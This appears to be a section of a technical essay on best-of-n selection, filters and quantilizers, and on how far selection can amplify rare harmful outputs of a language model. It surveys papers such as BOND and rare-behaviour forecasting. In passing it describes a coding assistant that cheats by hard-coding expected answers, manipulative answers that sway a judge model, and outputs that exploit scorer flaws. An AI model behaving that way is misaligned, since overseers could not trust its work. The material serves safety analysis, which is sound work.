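Selection can also be repeated on whole outputs. If a program runs best-of-n m times and then picks the best winner by the same score, the result is best-of-mn, because that winner is the best of all mn draws. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) state more generally in *BOND* that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round with n^M draws, so ten rounds at n = 4 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576.

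| Rounds at n = 4 | Equivalent n | Sum of the rounds' KL (nats) | KL from P (nats) | Most harm from a base rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.000004 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 0.000016 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 6.36 | 12.86 | 0.65 |

The KL figures assume that no output repeats. They exceed the sums because each round acts on the same outputs as the round before. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the distributions after one and two rounds. Then

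KL(Q₂||P) = KL(Q₂||Q₁) + average of log(Q₁/P) over draws from Q₂.

The first term is 0.64 nats and the second is 1.20. The second is larger because it averages over second-round winners, which rank higher than draws from Q₁, and higher-ranked outputs gained more probability in the first round. Averaged over draws from Q₁, it would also be 0.64. After a few rounds, each new round adds almost log 4, or 1.39 nats.

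This affects a calculation by Mudgal and colleagues, who applied blockwise selection to a model already trained on preferences. They gave the total divergence from the base model as about 5 nats, 2.5 from training and 2.5 from selection. In general, these figures can't be added. For instance, one round of best-of-32 gives a divergence of 2.5 nats, but two rounds under the same score give 5.9. The true total in their experiment could be higher or lower than 5, since the figure for selection was itself an upper bound.

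If the score changes from round to round, repeated selection is no longer equivalent to best-of-n^M, but the same limits apply. The procedure is a knockout tournament among n^M independent draws from P, so the general bounds for choosing one of a fixed number of draws hold.

### Filters applied more than once

Applying the same deterministic test a second time has no further effect. Every output that passed the first round will pass again, so the second round has an acceptance probability of 1 and adds no divergence.

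The effect of a relative test compounds when selection is repeated. Keeping the top tenth of outputs, and then the top tenth of those, leaves the top hundredth. After ten such rounds, the cap on density ratios is ten billion.

The effect of a randomized test also compounds if the test is rerun independently in each round. If it accepts output y with probability a(y), then after k rounds Q(y) is proportional to P(y) · a(y)^k. Suppose a judge model accepts ordinary answers 60% of the time and manipulative ones 90% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by 1.5. If 0.1% of answers are manipulative at first, the share rises to 0.15% after one round, 5.5% after ten and 77% after twenty. Saving the first verdict for each output and reusing it would prevent this compounding.

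### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Drawing a million outputs per answer takes too much compute for most uses, but training can approximate the result with much less. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND ("Best-of-N Distillation"), trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution of another model, called the anchor. In the iterative version, the anchor starts as the reference policy and is periodically replaced by the newly trained model. The next model therefore learns to imitate best-of-n sampling from a model that already imitates best-of-n.

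Experiments on news summarization tested this with n = 2 and n = 4, updating the anchor every 1,000 training steps. With a fixed anchor and n = 4, 8 or 16, the reward soon leveled off, earlier for smaller n. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising, while the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence stayed essentially the same. A later version of the method uses n = 2 and moves the anchor slightly at every step. On Gemma models with seven billion parameters, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy rose linearly during training. Repeating best-of-2 exactly would also produce roughly linear growth, adding nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, per round.

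*BOND* presents it as an advantage that developers needn't choose n or a penalty weight beforehand, but the length of training then determines how strong the selection is. The paper warns that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization, and too many rounds carry the same risk. It also conjectures that the method is more robust to flaws in the score because it uses only ranks. Using ranks limits the effect of extreme scores, but a harmful output that ranks first still gains the full factor of n in every round.

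*Faster WIND* (2024) analyzes how such iterated training converges and shows that outputs tied for the highest score keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy P. Without a penalty for moving away from P, infinitely many exact rounds would therefore have the same result as filtering P's outputs to keep only those with the highest score.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a model toward best-of-n in a single stage. They estimate each output's rank from a fixed set of samples and set n as a parameter, so they can strengthen selection by raising n without drawing more samples. In their tests on movie reviews, they tried values of n up to 512 and found that rank estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. But the statistical test compares the whole range of ranks and can easily miss errors in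 the top fraction of a percent. With 250 samples, all outputs that beat every sample get the same estimated rank, although best-of-512 would favor the best of these outputs over the rest.

### What training does to the bounds

The bounds do not cover a model trained on selected samples, which may generalize to outputs that the selected distribution almost never produces. For example, if the selected answers sound confident, the model could learn to sound confident on questions where the original model would have answered "I don't know."

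Amini and colleagues found that the simplest approach, ordinary training on best-of-n outputs, moved the model too far from the reference policy compared with other training methods. Their own method did better and came closest to best-of-n among the trained models they compared, but best-of-n itself still performed best.

Sessa and colleagues' results also show that training doesn't follow the theory exactly. When they replaced a periodically updated anchor with one that moved gradually, the reward rose at the same rate but the KL divergence was significantly lower. Under exact best-of-n, n determines both the average reward and the divergence, so at least one of the two models must have differed from the best-of-n distribution.

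A model can be very close to its target in KL divergence and still be much more harmful than the target. Both methods reduce KL(A||Q), where A is the trained model and Q is the best-of-n target (*BOND* also reduces the reverse divergence). Suppose that Q produces harm once in a million outputs and that training brings KL(A||Q) down to 0.1 nats. The earlier inequality for a KL budget implies that A could produce harm in about 1.2% of outputs, or 12,000 times as often as Q. This is a worst case, and neither paper reports a comparable increase.

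Each new round of selection starts from the trained model A. Best-of-4 makes an output at most four times as likely as it was under A, and so at most 4 · A(y)/P(y) times as likely as it was under the original model P. No theorem about selection limits A(y)/P(y). If training has made a harmful output 1,000 times as likely as it was under P, the next best-of-4 can raise that to as much as 4,000 times.

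## When do these guarantees protect in practice?

A limit on amplification protects users when the reference policy P rarely produces harmful answers and every draft comes from P. If the limit is a factor of 100, a rate of one harmful answer in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000, but the limit guarantees nothing if P's own rate is one in 50. The proofs also rely on three assumptions that real systems can violate: the drafts are independent, they follow the same P whose base rate was measured, and the selector returns one of them unchanged.

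### Where the premises fail

Draws are not independent if a program shows the model its earlier failures. Suppose a coding assistant writes up to ten drafts, and each prompt after the first includes the previous error message. The assistant cheats by hard-coding the expected answers in 1 in 10,000 first drafts, but in 1 in 50 later drafts. Ten independent draws at the first rate would give a limit of 0.001 on the chance of cheating. The counting argument still works if it adds up each draft's own rate, but the limit rises to 0.0001 + 9 × 0.02, or about 0.18.

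A measured base rate applies only to the sampling settings used in the measurement. One setting, temperature, controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. Suppose a harmful answer depends on a word with probability one in 10,000 at temperature 1, and a single harmless word has the remaining probability. At temperature 0.5, the model squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the harmful word's probability falls to about one in 100 million. A developer who measured harm at 0.5 and then raised the temperature to 1 to get more varied drafts would underestimate the new base rate by a factor of about 10,000.

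The limit also depends on the prompt. Attackers look for the prompts with the highest rates of harm, so the average rate over ordinary prompts is a poor estimate of the rate on theirs. Telling the model what the test checks also changes P, because the model may then write drafts aimed at the test. If any such change makes harm L times as likely in a single draw, the limit after selection also becomes L times as high.

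Even if the selector only chooses among drafts, the limit covers only the answer it returns. Suppose a filter tests programs by running them on a machine with real files. A program that deletes files does so whether or not it passes. By the earlier counting argument, the machine runs an average of ε/p harmful programs per returned answer with a filter, and nε with best-of-n. These averages equal the upper limits on the probability that the user receives a harmful answer.

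### How many clean samples does a guarantee take?

Suppose a developer wants at most one harmful answer in 10,000 from a filter with p = 0.01. Since the filter can amplify harm 100-fold, the base rate ε must be at most one in a million. The chance that m draws are all harmless is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε), which falls to 5% when

m = (log 20)/ε ≈ 3/ε.

The developer therefore needs about three million draws with no harmful outputs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the base rate is low enough. The developer can make the same claim after finding one harmful output in 4.7 million draws or two in 6.3 million.

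Testing the filtered output directly takes just as many draws, because the developer needs 30,000 accepted outputs with no harm among them, and each takes 100 draws on average. Someone has to judge only the 30,000 accepted outputs instead of all three million, but the result applies only to the filter that was tested.

A clean sample of three million draws from P covers every filter that passes at least 1% of outputs, best-of-n up to n = 100, and any judge or tournament that picks from up to 100 independent drafts, including those not yet built. Measuring P carries a 5% risk of false assurance only once, whereas testing each selector separately would carry that risk for every unsafe selector.

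If the three million draws come from many prompts, they show only that the average base rate is low. That is enough for best-of-100, but a filter that retries until something passes would also have to stop after 100 draws, because the limit on how much it can amplify harm otherwise varies from prompt to prompt.

Nobody is likely to read three million texts, so a classifier has to do most of the checking. If it catches half of the harmful outputs, the developer needs a clean sample of six million. If it also flags one harmless output in a thousand, people have to review about 6,000 false alarms in that sample.

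Selection can make a harm at most 100 times as common as in the model's ordinary output, even if nobody has thought of that harm. The figure of one in 10,000 doesn't apply to such harms, because people can't count harmful outputs they don't recognize, so the developer can claim only the factor of 100. That is reassuring if many people have used the model without selection and would have noticed the harm.

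### Small rates add up

A harm rate of one in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer among 10,000 independent answers, and an average of 100 harmful answers among a million. To keep the chance of any harm in a million answers below 1%, the rate must be about one in 100 million. If the selector can amplify harm 100-fold, the base model's rate must be one in ten billion, and confirming that by sampling would take 30 billion draws without a harmful answer.

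*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from far smaller samples. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows a particular behavior. It then uses the highest values in a small set of queries to predict the highest values in a much larger set.

The prediction relies on a regularity in the tail. Let t be the elicitation probability that only one query in k exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log t tends to fall as a power of k, so it shrinks by the same proportion each time k grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

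| One query in ... | has an elicitation probability above | −log t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 4.1 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows and extrapolate the others. The method plots −log(−log t) against log k for the ten highest values and fits a straight line.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text. They calculated it exactly by multiplying the model's token probabilities, so they could find a probability of one in a trillion without drawing trillions of samples. But this probability excludes outputs that give the same instructions in different words.

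One test of the method used 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

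Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when each query gets a single answer. If query i has elicitation probability q_i, this chance is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)...

It can be high even when every q_i is small. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for sets of up to 500,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment was closer to real use. It drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where harmful answers were especially rare, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The narrower range of values may explain part of the improvement, because the lowest nonzero estimate from 100 answers is 1%.

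These forecasts describe the model without selection. If the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1%, best-of-64 can raise that probability to as much as 47%. Underestimating a rare base rate by a factor of ten has about the same effect on the limit as drawing ten times as many candidates. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model but leave this problem to later work.

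### Is the base distribution safe?

These guarantees limit harm only relative to P, the distribution being filtered. Suppose P typed random letters and spaces. Any particular 20-character command would have a probability of about one in 4 × 10^28. A filter strict enough to return only one useful command would accept drafts so rarely that the bound would also allow a filter that returns only a destructive command of the same length. If P imitates competent people, the useful command may appear in one draft in ten and the destructive one in one draft in a million. A filter that passes one draft in ten then returns the destructive command with probability at most one in 100,000.

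*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, gives reasons to doubt that quantilizing adds much when the base distribution P is a language model trained on human writing. Choosing the best of many drafts makes the system more capable by returning outputs that are unlikely under P. But unlikely outputs also include dangerous ones, such as text in the role of a deceptive AI that pretends to be a human expert, so danger rises with capability. The computation required also grows quickly, since a hundred draws provide less than seven bits of selection.

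A reply below the essay argues that quantilizers were never meant to make such models safer, but to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, on tasks that need little filtering. The commenter thinks the bigger danger is a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

The disagreement depends largely on how common good outputs are compared with harmful ones. If one draft in 20 solves a problem and one in ten million is harmful, a filter that passes only solutions keeps the chance of a harmful output at or below one in 500,000. If only one draft in a billion solves the problem, the bound allows the filter to multiply that chance by up to a billion, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful for mild selection, where successes are fairly common, but not for finding outputs that P almost never produces.

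Prompting can bypass the bound. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model to write as an extremely capable person. This changes P, so neither a base rate measured with an ordinary prompt nor a filter's 1/p limits the result. A commenter describes a related method for models trained on data that include rewards, in which the prompt requests an output with a reward in the top 5%. If the model had learned the distribution perfectly, this would be a 0.05-quantilizer that discards no drafts. But the cap of 20 would depend on how accurately the model had learned the distribution, whereas a program that discards real drafts enforces the cap.

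Even with a trustworthy P, the cutoff can be wrong. A loose cutoff passes mostly mediocre outputs, while a strict one may pass only outputs that exploit flaws in the score. If every high-scoring output is harmful, no cutoff helps. Accepting anything that scores within 10% of the best possible score avoids mediocre outputs but sets no fixed cap on harm amplification, because only one output in a billion might score that high. Giving full marks to every adequate answer is safer, since many ordinary outputs can then pass.

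Selecting from a model that imitates people makes sense for tasks where doing somewhat better than a typical person is enough. People must also rarely cause the harm, even if they would forget to mention it when designing a score. The second condition fails when people don't know that something is harmful. In the late 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for morning sickness, unaware that it caused birth defects. A model that imitated their prescriptions would have had a high base rate of this harm, so a cap on amplification would have offered little protection.

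### When the scorer's mistakes are the harm

The worst case for best-of-n is that the harmful outputs rank highest. This is realistic when the harm comes from bad outputs that the scorer overrates, because the error itself raises their scores. If one output in a thousand is worthless but outscores every good one, best-of-5,000 returns a worthless output more than 99% of the time.

In their 2022 experiments on this kind of decline, Gao and colleagues treated one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and let best-of-n select on a less reliable proxy. Their fitted curve for the gain in gold score, d · (α − β · d), peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Since d is the square root of the KL formula, the formula's value is four times as large at that point as at the peak. If quality peaked at n = 16, for example, the gain would be gone at n of about 4,200. The constants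 depend on the scorer, so the turning point for one scorer may not apply to another.

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by comparing best-of-n with a better policy, G, that one would like to match. Their analysis uses the coverage of G, which is the average of G(y)/P(y) over draws from G. If G is the model restricted to correct answers and the model is right with probability p, the coverage is 1/p. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and once n is large enough relative to the coverage, the average quality of best-of-n falls short of G's by at most

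R · C/n + √n · e,

where C is the coverage, R is the highest possible quality and e is the scorer's root mean squared error under P. The first term shrinks as a larger batch becomes more likely to contain a good output. The second, which grows with n, is the limit on the winner's scoring error given earlier.

The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to e^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, whereas an ideal method achieves a shortfall proportional to e. If a better scorer reduced e by a factor of eight, the guaranteed shortfall would fall by a factor of four for best-of-n and eight for the ideal method. Best-of-n matches the ideal method up to a logarithmic factor if all of G's density ratios are below a modest limit. This holds for right-or-wrong answers when correct ones are fairly common, because G's ratio is 1/p for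 every correct answer.

Their alternative to best-of-n, called inference-time pessimism, aims for the density ratio

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of selection and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold λ and never exceeds 1 + R/β, however many drafts the program draws. Extra draws therefore bring the program closer to a fixed target instead of strengthening the selection.

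Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and inference-time pessimism on grade-school math problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the reference policy, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and inference-time pessimism raised it by 12.4%. The setup gives inference-time pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

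Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success by win rate instead of average true quality, which they argue is artificial when people only compare pairs of answers. They measure the scorer's error by w, the share of random pairs from P on which it disagrees with the true preference, counting a disagreement about a tie as half. Since best-of-n has a cap of n, the win rate according to the scorer differs from the true one by at most n · w. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n has the best general guarantee of any method that samples from P and scores the drafts, up to a logarithmic factor.

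| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate |
| Scorer's error under P | Root mean squared error, e | Share of pairs misjudged, w |
| Limit on error after best-of-n | √n · e | n · w |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n when n is too large | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails |

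Sriraman and Block point out that the two results don't contradict each other. In both, tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for right-or-wrong answers, and scoring errors dominate when there are too many draws. The right n can be quite small. For a scorer that misjudges one pair in ten, the limit n · w reaches 1 at n = 10, which is uninformative because a win rate can't change by more than 1.

Sriraman and Block propose sampling from the top 1/M of outputs, which is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate this, a program can draw N outputs and return a random one from the best N/M, rounded up. It doesn't need a threshold. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, it returns one of the top ten, and its win rate by the scorer's own ranking is 0.9945 if no scores tie, compared with 0.995 for an exact filter.

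This approximation also satisfies the cap exactly. On average, N · P(y) of the N drafts equal y, and the program returns each draft with probability at most M/N, so y becomes at most M times as likely as under P. Drawing more drafts improves the approximation without raising the limit on harm.

Win-rate guarantees are less useful for safety when the severity of bad answers matters, because win rate measures how often an answer is better or worse, not by how much. Suppose a system gives a slightly better answer than P 99% of the time and a disastrous one the rest of the time. Its win rate is about 99%, and it would be the same if the bad answers were only slightly worse than usual. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee good average quality. Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, but that is little reassurance to a developer worried about rare but severe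 harm.
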